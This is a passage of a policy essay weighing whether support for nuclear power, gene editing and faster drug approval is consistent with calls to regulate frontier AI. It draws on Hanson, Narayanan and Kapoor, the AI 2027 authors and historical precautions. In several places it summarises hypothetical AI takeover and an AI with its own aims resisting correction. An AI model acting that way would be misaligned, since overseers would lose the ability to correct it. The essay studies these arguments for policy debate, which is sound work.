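# Is it inconsistent to favour most new technologies and ask for AI to be regulated?

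## The charge of inconsistency and what would make it true

Over the past decade or so, a growing number of researchers, writers and politicians have asked governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence, slow its development, or halt it for a time, because they think it might cause a catastrophe. "AI safety advocate" here means anyone who asks for this. Many advocates worry most about superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly all intellectual work, and about misalignment, in which an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The rules advocates propose mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

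Many people who want AI regulated also want other technologies to move faster. They would build more nuclear plants, permit more genetic engineering, approve drugs sooner and let cities put up more housing. Critics call this combination of views inconsistent.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, are a clear case. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody should build superintelligence. On the book's website, under the question *Are you anti-technology?*, they say that they champion nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that later medicine can revive them), augmenting human intelligence, and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment. If an invention endangers only customers who understand the risk, they would let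 the customers choose. They even approve of some technologies that hurt bystanders. For example, they think industrialisation was worth it, although Londoners got lung cancer from burning coal. They make an exception of superintelligent AI because its builders would be gambling with the whole species.

### The "Luddite" award of 2015

The charge is older than the book. In December 2015 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published ten nominees for its annual Luddite Award, named after the English machine-breakers of the early nineteenth century. ITIF (2015) listed "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse alongside the Center for Food Safety, which was fighting genetically modified food, and several states that had banned red light cameras. It described all ten as examples of the same "neo-Luddism". After a month of public voting, ITIF (2016) announced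 that the AI "alarmists" had won with 27 percent of the vote.

The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, named Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as offenders but denied that either was personally a Luddite. He complained that talk of doom would frighten policymakers and the public and so erode support for research. A year earlier, the foundation had treated Musk's company as the injured innovator. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards*, the main winner that year was the group of state governments that had stopped Tesla from selling its cars directly to buyers.

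The computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark replied before the vote was over, in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015), that if Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, Bill Gates and Musk are Luddites, the word has lost its meaning. This is a fair reply to name-calling, but it doesn't address consistency, since a person can love technology and still apply a double standard to one branch of it. Their comparison with weapons addresses consistency better. Biologists and chemists supported bans on biological and chemical weapons, and biology and chemistry continued to flourish. Here Russell and Tegmark distinguish a weapon from a field of research and base a rule on that difference.

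They also insisted that the aim was to make sure AI research could continue, not to slow it. Many advocates can no longer say this. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and others now ask for much more.

### Four complaints under one name

Atkinson's criticism mixed several complaints, and later critics have mixed them too. They need different answers.

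One complaint is that people who favour most new technologies but want AI regulated treat similar cases differently. Frazier, in *From Paralysis to Progress*, starts from the Abundance movement's central claim that well-meant procedures pile up until nothing gets built. He regrets that this thinking has yet to reach AI policy, and he likens state AI laws to the state-level rules that slowed housing and public transport. On this view, anyone who accepts the diagnosis for housing should explain why they reject it for AI. The Roots of Progress, an organisation that promotes technological and industrial progress, supports many reforms to reduce such barriers, including easier permits for infrastructure, looser zoning, a nuclear regulator that weighs benefits against costs, legal supersonic flight over land, and a lighter burden on new drugs, which it says take about a decade and a billion dollars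 to approve.

A second complaint is that every generation had people who said that this time the danger was real, and most of them were wrong. The essay *Will AI kill us all?*, which is sympathetic to progress and also takes AI safety seriously, finds opposition to new technology in the name of safety as far back as the railway proposals of 1820s Britain. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* argues that exaggerated fear of nuclear power led to rules that stifled it, and that fear of AI could do the same to AI. The economist Robin Hanson has argued at length from past warnings of this kind. But this complaint is about forecasting, specifically which set of past cases (the reference class) a forecast about AI should be based on. An advocate of AI regulation could be wrong about the danger, as many were before, without being inconsistent.

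Critics also say that people who distrusted regulators have begun to trust them. For example, someone who has argued for years that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stifled nuclear power now wants a new agency for AI, whose officials will respond to the same incentives. This objection draws on public choice, the study of regulators and politicians as people with incentives of their own. A critic can accept that AI is dangerous and still doubt that regulation is the right remedy. The objection applies only to advocates who did distrust regulators, and some libertarians have defended AI regulation on libertarian premises.

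The final complaint is about motives. Economists use the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for the two groups that supported banning alcohol, Baptists out of conviction and bootleggers because they sold it illegally. *Will AI kill us all?* warns that campaigns in the name of safety tend to attract both types. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) sees no reason to expect society to handle AI better after a delay, and remarks that slowing down becomes coherent if its advocates plan to take power themselves and need the time. The philosopher Émile Torres objects to the ideology, grouping effective altruists, rationalists and several related schools under the acronym TESCREAL and calling them dangerous, in part because of their taste for wild thought experiments. Asterisk's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* is a rebuttal. Torres's criticism is hard to reconcile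 with the Luddite Award, because the T stands for transhumanism, the project of improving human beings by technology.

Advocates' motives don't affect the strength of the argument for regulation, because that argument consists of claims about AI systems and about rules. If a leaked memo proved that every advocate takes money from a large AI company that wants to burden its smaller rivals with paperwork, the models would be no easier to control, a catastrophe would be no less likely, and a licensing rule would be no less able to prevent one. Funding doesn't weaken the case against regulation either. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that venture capitalists and AI executives fund to fight such rules, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

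Motives do matter in two more limited ways, both of which are reasons to read the argument and the bill closely. If a voter believes in the danger only because certain experts vouch for it, evidence that the experts profit from the belief should lower her confidence, at least until she has checked the argument some other way. A self-interested ally may also help draft the bill, and a sound case for a rule could then lead to a bad one.

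### When two verdicts conflict

The complaint that advocates treat like cases differently is the one that accuses them of inconsistency in the strict sense. Favouring most new technologies while asking for AI to be regulated is inconsistent in this sense only if they accept no rule that makes a difference between the cases relevant. A difference is relevant if a stated rule counts it as a reason to treat the cases differently.

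Say a person would permit technology A and restrict technology B. She is consistent if there is a rule R and a fact F such that

- she accepts R, and R makes F a reason for restriction;
- she believes that F holds of B and does not hold of A.

If she can't produce such a pair, she has to give up one of the verdicts or find a rule she is willing to accept.

Consistency is an easy test to pass. A town councillor passes it if she votes to let red buses into the centre and keep blue ones out because she thinks blue vehicles do not belong on the road. Her colleague also passes if he votes to admit electric buses and bar diesel ones because he believes that diesel buses explode in the rain. Both are consistent, even though she has a silly rule and he has a false belief. So an advocate who shows that her views on reactors and on AI are consistent has shown very little. She still has to defend her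 rule and show that AI has the feature her rule is based on.

The test has some force because a rule covers every case that falls under it, not just the two that prompted it. The first councillor's rule would also count against her driving to the meeting in a blue car. Likewise, suppose an advocate says that governments should restrict whatever might harm people who never agreed to the risk. This rule separates AI from human challenge trials, but it also counts against reactors, cars and most of the industrial revolution, so an advocate who favours those things is inconsistent.

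Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this trap with their remark about London's coal. They draw the line at a gamble with the entire species, made worse by an immature field and poor odds, rather than at harm to bystanders. A reactor accident can kill people who had no say, but it cannot kill everyone, so nuclear power stays on the permitted side along with cryonics and the trials. A critic could best challenge the inclusion of human intelligence augmentation on their list, since a much cleverer generation would almost certainly affect people other than the volunteers. Still, their verdicts pass the test, though the test can't establish whether superintelligence would in fact put the species at stake.

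A person can pass the test by reaching a verdict first and then making up a rule to fit it. The best check is probably whether she held the rule before AI came along, or whether she sticks to it when it puts her at a disadvantage.

A person can consistently want less regulation for reactors and more for AI without pointing to a relevant difference between the technologies, because the two start from very different levels of regulation. Suppose 0 means no rules and 10 means a ban. Someone who thinks reactors are now at 8 and AI is at 1, and who wants both at 4, is asking for opposite changes so that the two are treated equally.

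### What advocates ask for

How much an advocate has to explain depends on what she wants. A poll on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible by quantitative reasoning and that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, gives an idea of the spread. The options in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* run from subsidies for a faster race to never building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that matches people across the board). In between come the following, among others:

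- "responsible scaling" policies, under which a company promises more safeguards as its models grow more capable;
- liability on the model of SB 1047, a California bill of 2024 that the governor vetoed;
- a cap on the size of training runs;
- a pause if AI causes a disaster like Chernobyl, or if unemployment passes about 20 percent;
- a pause now, by one country alone or by all together;
- a shutdown for decades.

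According to the summary in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, 13 percent of the 39 voters wanted AGI never built, 26 percent wanted some form of pause now, and 21 percent wanted one after a particular event or threshold. Another 31 percent preferred some other regulation, and 5 percent wanted to speed up. The voters were few and chose to take part, so the percentages show little except that people within one movement disagree a great deal.

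There is little or no inconsistency in favouring most new technologies while asking for the mildest forms of AI regulation, such as transparency duties and audits. Transparency duties require a company to publish its safety plans and report serious incidents, and audits let outsiders check its claims. People who support nuclear power generally want reactors to be inspected, and the rules they accept for plant operators are stricter than these measures would be for AI companies.

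The conditional pause is harder to defend than it looks. Supporters of nuclear power often complain that governments overreacted to Chernobyl. If they would also halt AI after an accident on that scale, they need to explain why the same reaction would be wise the second time. They might argue that we learn little from a reactor accident about the next reactor of a different design, but would learn a lot from an AI accident about the next model. The same people would reject outright a global halt lasting decades for reactors, gene editing or new drugs. Only a very large difference between AI and those technologies could justify such a halt for AI, which is presumably why those who ask for the most, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, rely on the risk of extinction.

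### Who holds both views

Examples of people and funders who hold both views are easy to find. *Ninety-five theses on AI* includes the claim that a person can be an "accelerationist" on housing, transport, health care and space and still worry about future AI. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 as a California state senator, also wrote laws that make it harder for cities to block new housing. Among funders, the clearest example is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. JOLT Digest, published by Harvard's *Journal of Law & Technology*, reported its plan to spend more than $100 million on economic growth and faster science, with some surprise at how sceptical of regulation the announcement sounded. Open Philanthropy also funds a good part of AI safety work. Landau-Taylor, a critic of that work, puts its 2024 grants to small AI policy organisations at about $15 million.

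Nobody seems to have measured how common it is to favour most new technologies and also want AI regulated. The obvious way to find out would be to survey the same advocates about reactors, gene editing, drug approval and AI rules, but no published survey appears to have done this. The existing evidence is indirect.

Respondents in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* ranked AI risks and global health highest, with biosecurity next. That suggests that effective altruists do not single out AI as the one dangerous technology, since engineered pathogens are a major concern in biosecurity. The ranking does not cover nuclear power. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 researchers who work on preventing misalignment, but asked about their demographics, their personalities and their views on the research itself. Astral Codex Ten's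 *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) had 5,975 respondents, all readers of a blog popular with rationalists, a community built around clear reasoning that took up AI risk early. The published highlights cover Long COVID, architecture and the punishment of shoplifters, and give no figures on nuclear power or AI regulation. Most of the individual answers can be downloaded, so anyone could check whether the full data cover those two topics.

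Genetic engineering is a partial exception. In 2016, about two in three readers of LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, said they would have a child genetically modified for improvement, not only to prevent disease. However, not all of these readers wanted AI regulated.

The complaint about trust in regulators depends on advocates having once been sceptical of government, and survey data support this only for a minority. In LessWrong's *2022 Survey Results*, which covered fewer than 200 people, 33.9 percent called themselves libertarian, the largest single group. Liberals, social democrats and socialists together made up about half. Effective altruists lean further left, and fewer than one in ten are libertarians. A social democrat who has always wanted firm rules for drugs, banks and power stations, and now wants them for AI, has not changed her mind about regulators.

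Legislators' views are even harder to infer. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a bill a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the split this fight exposed on the American right between libertarian technologists and populists. Many of the 99 favour deregulation elsewhere, but a senator could have voted this way to protect her state's powers, or children online, without considering superintelligence. A list comparing legislators' votes on reactors and permits with their votes on frontier AI would be more useful, but there doesn't seem to be one.

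The movement is also broadening. Landau-Taylor had already counted several other groups that wanted AI restricted: people worried about misinformation and bias, Hollywood unions, and moralists who dislike machine-made "slop". He writes that some of those who feared extinction called these groups Luddites, while others wanted them as allies. By the spring of 2026 the alliance had developed much further. Transformer reported that opponents of data centres and the senator Bernie Sanders were leading a populist backlash against the industry, and that Soares and Yudkowsky had met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a broad movement would eventually drop its demands about extinction risk.

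The charge fails for a different reason against some of these newer allies, who dislike a good deal of modern technology. Sanders campaigned for president on a moratorium on renewing nuclear plants' licences. He may be wrong about nuclear power and AI, but he is consistent in wanting to restrict both.

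## The case for judging AI as earlier technologies were judged

An advocate who wants to speed up nuclear power and slow down AI has to name a relevant difference between them. The most direct opponents of this position reply that people have always been able to name such a difference. They argue that every big technology was new in some way, that somebody thought the novelty made it dangerous, and that the societies that listened to these warnings mostly came to regret it.

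### Hanson's argument from the record

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues this in *This Time Is Always Different*, a short post of 2026 on his blog Overcoming Bias. His argument runs as follows:

1. The world has been through many huge changes in the last few centuries, and most of them were unprecedented by some measure.
2. Most of the people who resisted a change had welcomed earlier ones, and could describe a way in which the new one might lead to huge losses.
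3. They often managed to block a change in some large region for a time, and on average those regions did badly.
4. So anyone who wants to resist a particular change needs concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually harmful compared with that record.

The second step undercuts a common defence. An advocate of regulation may say that she is no Luddite because she loves nuclear power and gene editing, but the typical opponent of change also likes other technologies. Hanson never claimed that she was hostile to technology in general, and her support for those two shows only that she isn't.

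The argument depends mostly on the third step. Hanson grants that each big change in the past probably did risk huge losses, but he claims that blocking such changes went worse. He believes that too many cultural changes are now harming the world, but he sees little hope of slowing change overall and little reason to block a few changes at random.

He then goes through the differences that people claim for AI. He rejects three of them:

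- AIs amount to a new alien species;
- they will merge into a single agent;
- their effects are beyond forecasting.

He doesn't dispute the others, but he doesn't see why they should take AI out of the class of big changes:

- AIs will have more intelligence and power;
- they might lie;
- the change will be faster;
- it will affect more parts of society;
- it will cost people their jobs, for which he would set up insurance;
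- it involves changes in the architecture of brains;
- it doesn't involve DNA.

He would also use legal liability as a modest deterrent against the worse scenarios.

Hanson rejects the comparison with aliens because he regards AIs as our descendants. He argues that people make them out of human writing, so they inherit human values, including some respect for ancestors. We expect our children to differ from us, to disagree with us and eventually to win, and he would be as tolerant of AIs. A reader objected that evolution is full of descendants that killed off their ancestors. Hanson answered that expecting something means giving it a probability above 50 percent, and that evolution being "rife with" examples doesn't justify a probability that high. This is true, but an advocate of regulation doesn't need a probability above 50 percent, since a father who thought there was a 10 percent chance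 that his son would murder him would take precautions.

He adds that a pause would teach us little, since most of what people know about AI comes from using it, and that a committee with the power to pause AI would probably never lift the pause.

The post doesn't list the regions that blocked change or measure how badly they did. When a reader asked for examples, Hanson named nuclear energy. The reader pointed out that hundreds of reactors are running, and Hanson replied that the potential was vastly larger. He may well be right about the average, but the post doesn't provide the evidence.

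### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give a much fuller account of why AI should follow the usual pattern. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal". They expect AI to matter about as much as those did, and they reject the view of AI as a separate species that might escape human control.

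"AI as Normal Technology" divides what people loosely call AI progress into four stages. Researchers invent methods, such as the large language model. Companies use the methods to build applications, and people and firms adopt them. Then organisations, laws and habits adapt, which usually takes longest. Methods can improve overnight, but society feels the effects only after the later stages, each of which can only happen so fast.

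Electricity is the main historical example for this argument. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power had little measurable effect on productivity. Factory owners who installed it gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The software company Epic offered hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having spotted the sepsis first. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more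 than two decades because nobody could let them practise freely on public roads.

In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades, however fast the methods improve. In a guide to the essay, published in September 2025 in their newsletter of the same name, they found it strange that a disappointing new model from OpenAI had persuaded people of their view. Their argument never depended on progress stalling, so neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it.

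They think AI does its good and its harm when people deploy it, so they want safeguards at that stage. They favour resilience, meaning steps taken in advance to limit the damage when something goes wrong, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more expertise in government and better AI tools for defenders. They oppose non-proliferation, which means limiting who can have powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run).

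Part of their objection is practical. The knowledge is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so enforcement would have to grow harsher every year. They also think that relying on a few suppliers is dangerous in itself, citing the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when so many machines shared the same flaws. And controls are often put on the model when they would work better elsewhere. Controls on a model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, but the recipient's mail filter has a decent chance of catching the fraud.

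Even so, they do not oppose regulation. They credit safety rules with ending races to the bottom in garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mines and aviation. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of their view, a new technology normally goes through an early period of "safety chaos" that regulators eventually bring under control. So someone who judges AI as earlier technologies were judged may still want quite a lot of rules.

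They also admit that their policy of open models and many competing developers, which makes society more resilient if AI is a normal technology, could let a superintelligence loose if they are wrong. They don't believe a compromise would avoid this problem.

Their best-known critic is Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, he and his colleagues object that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest will set the pace. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but its doctors are already asking chatbots about their patients without approval. The boldest adopters are the AI companies, which face few barriers to using their own models for research. If their research sped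 up enough, slow adoption in hospitals would hardly matter.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that this mostly didn't address their argument. They think the obstacles to building and using powerful AI, such as the need for real-world feedback, lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by redesigning itself. But they acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems.

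The two sides then published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. It defines "strong AGI" as systems that can learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans do, only faster and more cheaply. All five agreed that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, but that strong AGI won't be normal at all if anyone develops and deploys it within the next decade. The three from *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years.

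An advocate who expects strong AGI soon can, without inconsistency, accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about electricity and still ask for special treatment of AI, because by their own account the comparison fails in the case she is worried about. She disagrees with them about how soon strong AGI will arrive. The statement also shows how much regulation both camps accept in the meantime: independent audits, duties on developers to disclose their safety measures, and no autonomous control of critical systems.

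Narayanan and Kapoor have since defended both the forecast and the policy. Their essay index, *at a glance*, lists an August 2026 essay that uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they answer a critic who found AI's economic effects normal so far but its risks abnormal. He cited cyberattacks, biological weapons and the emergence of capabilities nobody planned, and he wanted limits on what companies may release. They set out the drawbacks of such intervention and what governments could do for resilience without it.

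### The argument against precaution

Other writers object to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that permit or require restrictions before anyone has proven harm. Their argument doesn't depend on predictions about AI, because they think restricting first is bad practice with any technology.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought this view to a wide audience in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the fear of AI a moral panic. He argued that expecting software to want to kill us is a category error, because software isn't alive and didn't evolve to fight for survival. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a few months later, he called the precautionary principle an enemy of progress, blamed it for holding back nuclear power, and wrote that slowing AI would lead to deaths.

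The policy analyst Adam Thierer had worked out a more careful version a decade earlier under the name "permissionless innovation". His 2014 book of that title warned that people will invent less if hypothetical worst cases guide policy. *Radical Optionality* summarises what this means for AI: governments would enforce existing laws and help the industry agree on voluntary standards. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), draws on Thierer and describes a cycle in which people first marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church, for example, hailed the printing press as a "divine art" before it came to see it as a threat. Dickinson would leave most new dangers to the general law of contract, negligence and crime, since a fraud committed with AI is still a fraud. His examples of the effects of special rules include a Mississippi law requiring social media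 companies to check their users' ages, which led the small network Bluesky to leave the state.

In his 2026 letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and prominent teacher of AI, compares fear of AI to fear of nuclear energy. He says that oil companies spread fear of reactors for years, and that the results included millions of early deaths from air pollution. Ng respects people who sincerely believe that AI may cause human extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He would limit applications that harm people, whether or not they use AI, but would not restrict the development of the technology.

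From the New World's *The Enemies of Progress* likens the campaign against AI to the 1970s campaign against nuclear power. It describes well-funded activists who want to destroy a young science over doomsday scenarios, and the reader naturally thinks of AI until the essay reveals that it means nuclear power. This only shows that the two campaigns sound alike, and a justified campaign, such as one against leaded petrol, would have sounded much the same.

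These writers are right that caution also has victims, and that they are hard to see. Nobody can name the people who died of coal smoke because a utility cancelled a reactor. Regulators who count the deaths a technology might cause but ignore those it might prevent will restrict too much. But counting both does not justify a general rule of waiting for proof of harm before regulating. Dickinson's remedy works when the harm is small enough for somebody to pay for it and the victims are alive to sue. If a company's product started a pandemic, the company would be bankrupt long before the courts had finished. Few supporters of permissionless innovation would let a start-up enrich uranium without prior approval.

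Ng's distinction between applications and development is a better guide, and it probably gives the right answer most of the time. It depends on the assumption that harm begins when someone uses the technology. This is true of spreadsheets but much less clear for research on deadly viruses, where an accident can happen in the laboratory.

### Which past cases to count

Hanson, Andreessen and Ng all forecast from past cases, but AI belongs to several classes of cases, and their forecasts depend on which one they choose. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. For example, an insurer estimating how long a 40-year-old smoker who runs marathons will live would predict a much shorter life using data on smokers than using data on marathon runners.

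If AI is another big economic change like steam, electricity and the internet, the natural forecast is a few rough decades followed by a better world. Many people lost their jobs in those earlier changes and some lost their lives, but most of their descendants ended up richer, and none of the changes came close to killing everyone.

That clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is short. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance of disaster in the next case at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* cases without one. That gives 1 in 12 after ten big changes and about 1 in 100 after a hundred. Neither figure is an estimate of the risk from AI, but they show that a few cases without disaster can't rule out much. The record is even weaker evidence about extinction, because if an earlier technology had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

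AI could also be classed with weapons. Nuclear bombs killed more than 100,000 people in 1945 and nobody in war since, while the countries that had them built thousands more. This comparison suggests a race between states, long quiet periods and a small chance of catastrophe. Normal regulation is also different for weapons, since hardly anyone thinks private citizens should be free to own nerve gas. Narayanan and Kapoor think weapons are the wrong comparison for civilian AI. They argue that if an ordinary application fails, the damage is mostly local, as it is with a power plant, and that countries never raced each other into unsafe reactors as they raced to build bombs. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

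The forecast is worst if AI is classed as the arrival of a more capable competitor. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into Europe. Chimpanzees survive, but only in the forest humans have left them. In cases like these, the weaker party usually loses control of most resources and sometimes disappears. Hanson would say that this is the wrong class, because humans are making AIs in their own image. He would instead compare humans and AIs to parents and children, another reference class, which gives a much more reassuring forecast.

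Freitas Groff (2023) tried a range of such reference classes to see how much the estimates varied. Depending on which ones he used and how he combined them, the starting estimate for human extinction from AGI by 2070 ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 percent. The estimate for AGI gaining control over the resources that humans now hold ran from 5 to 60 percent, with averages between about 16 and 26 percent. Most of the classes didn't support a probability of extinction above one half, so they offer little support for near-certainty of doom, but they don't justify treating the danger as negligible either. In his estimates, humans are more likely to survive and lose control of many of their resources than to go extinct.

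Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk has no useful reference class, whereas insurers can price car accidents because there have been so many. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) makes their case at length, though they concede there that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. Their argument is consistent with their use of the history of electricity to predict slow adoption of AI, because there are many past cases of societies adopting general-purpose technologies and none of human extinction.

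It doesn't follow that a government may treat an unmeasured risk as zero. Alexander and his colleagues give COVID as their example. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the new virus. "Growthers" looked at how fast it was spreading and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that the world seldom changes quickly and that very bad scenarios rarely happen. The base-raters had the better general rule, and they were wrong. (Alexander's group admits that one could answer with scares that came to nothing, and mentions Halley's Comet in 1910.)

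Perhaps it is best to choose a different class of past cases for each question, according to what would cause the outcome. Firms have to reorganise before they can profit from AI, as they did with electric motors, so past economic changes are a sensible guide to how quickly AI will spread through offices and factories. Neanderthals lost out to rivals who wanted the same land and game. That history is a guide to AI only if AI systems come to pursue aims of their own that conflict with ours, and we cannot settle whether they will by counting past technologies.

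### Warnings that proved right

The crudest version of the argument from past warnings relies on a single false alarm. Scott Alexander discussed an example in his April 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument*. According to this argument, people once feared that coffee would ruin society (Charles II of England tried to close the coffeehouses in 1675), society survived, and so AI will turn out fine too. Alexander answered that people have also worried about things that then happened, and asked how we know that AI isn't one of those. He found it hard to see what the coffee story was supposed to prove, since it shows only that people can be wrong about danger, which nobody denies.

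Even a fair count of warnings wouldn't settle what to do. Suppose 95 out of 100 warnings were false, and acting on a true one prevents a disaster. If every precaution does the same amount of harm, heeding all 100 warnings is still worth it when the average disaster would do more than 20 times as much harm as one precaution. Hanson's argument is better than the coffee story because he looks at what happened to the people who heeded the warnings. But it needs a fair sample, and several of the best-known true warnings don't fit his pattern.

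In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, and Alice Hamilton, Harvard's expert on industrial poisons, warned that the lead would slowly poison the public. They lost the argument, and rich countries began to phase out lead only in the 1970s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

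The sedative thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957. When a company applied to sell it in the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. She first worried about nerve damage in adults. She had no proof that the drug harmed babies, but she didn't need any, because the law required the company to show that it was safe. By the time its German maker withdrew it in November 1961, it had harmed about 10,000 babies around the world, very few of them American. This was a clear case of precaution, and the country that blocked the drug did far better than those that allowed it.

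In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would break down high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields us from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to cut CFC production under the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined.

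Historians can see what Kelsey prevented because other countries sold the drug. Usually an averted harm leaves no trace, and people can measure only the precaution's drawbacks. One of Hanson's readers, who still thought the AI "doomers" were probably wrong, argued that when opponents of a change are right, they usually win and the change never happens, so the changes that went ahead over objections will mostly be good ones. Leaded petrol shows that opponents who are right can lose. But the same selection affects lists of big changes that regions blocked, because an invention gets onto such a list only if somebody adopted it and it became important. Regulators have turned down a great many drugs, and nobody remembers the useless or harmful ones as big changes that America missed.

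Another reader objected that Hanson's evidence comes from regions, while many advocates want a pause everywhere. When a region blocks a technology, part of its loss is falling behind its neighbours, which wouldn't happen under a global pause. This seems right, but a global pause could still bring large losses. A region that made a mistake could see that its neighbours were doing well and buy what they had invented, whereas a world that paused by mistake would have nobody to learn from or buy from. The regional record may therefore make a global pause look either worse or better than it would be. It also remains a fair guide to rules that a single state or country passes, which so far describes most AI legislation.

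The true warnings also help Hanson's case because they concerned particular products and gave specific reasons. Governments could restrict lead additives, thalidomide and CFCs without halting chemistry or medicine, and car makers and refrigerator makers found substitutes. Henderson and Hamilton knew that lead is a poison, Molina and Rowland had worked out the reactions, and Kelsey could point to the missing safety data. An advocate who wants to stop a whole line of AI development is asking for more than any of them did, so Hanson is entitled to ask her for reasons at least as specific.

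## The case that AI is an exception

Advocates of separate rules for AI argue that a failure could kill everyone and leave no second try, that the science is too immature, and that progress could accelerate out of control once AI systems start improving AI. They also argue that a dangerous system would be easy to copy, and that an AI can have its own aims and resist correction. These all sound like good reasons to be careful, but some sound equally good when applied to nuclear power or genetic engineering, which many of these advocates want more of.

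One way to test the reasons for treating AI as an exception is to apply each one to the technologies of 1975. The United States then had dozens of nuclear reactors running and many more planned, and biologists had recently learned to put genes from other species into bacteria. Suppose a reason would have required someone in 1975, knowing only what informed people knew then, to ban reactors or engineered microbes, or halt them for decades. An advocate of AI regulation who is glad those technologies went ahead can't rely on that reason alone. A reason that supports only inspection and licensing passes the test, because nearly everyone agrees that reactors needed both.

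### Everyone is at stake

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why AI differs in one word, "scope", by which they mean that its builders would be gambling with the entire human species. The public's lack of consent to that gamble can't be the deciding point, because the same objection would have condemned nuclear power in 1975. An objection based on the threat to everyone would not have condemned it, since no reactor accident could end the species.

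Engineered microbes came closer to threatening everyone. Some biologists feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, but hardly anyone expected it to kill the whole human population.

The harm of extinction may also go beyond the deaths it causes. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent of people, because it would also prevent all future generations.

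Still, scope concerns only how bad the worst outcome is. Not counting future generations, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, fewer than air pollution causes in a day, and a 1 percent chance comes to 80 million. So an advocate who relies on scope also needs some reason to think the probability isn't tiny.

Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They did the calculation, satisfied themselves that it couldn't happen, and went ahead. I think scope should be used this way, to raise the standard of proof while still letting a technology that meets it proceed. Nobody knows how to do the equivalent calculation for superintelligence.

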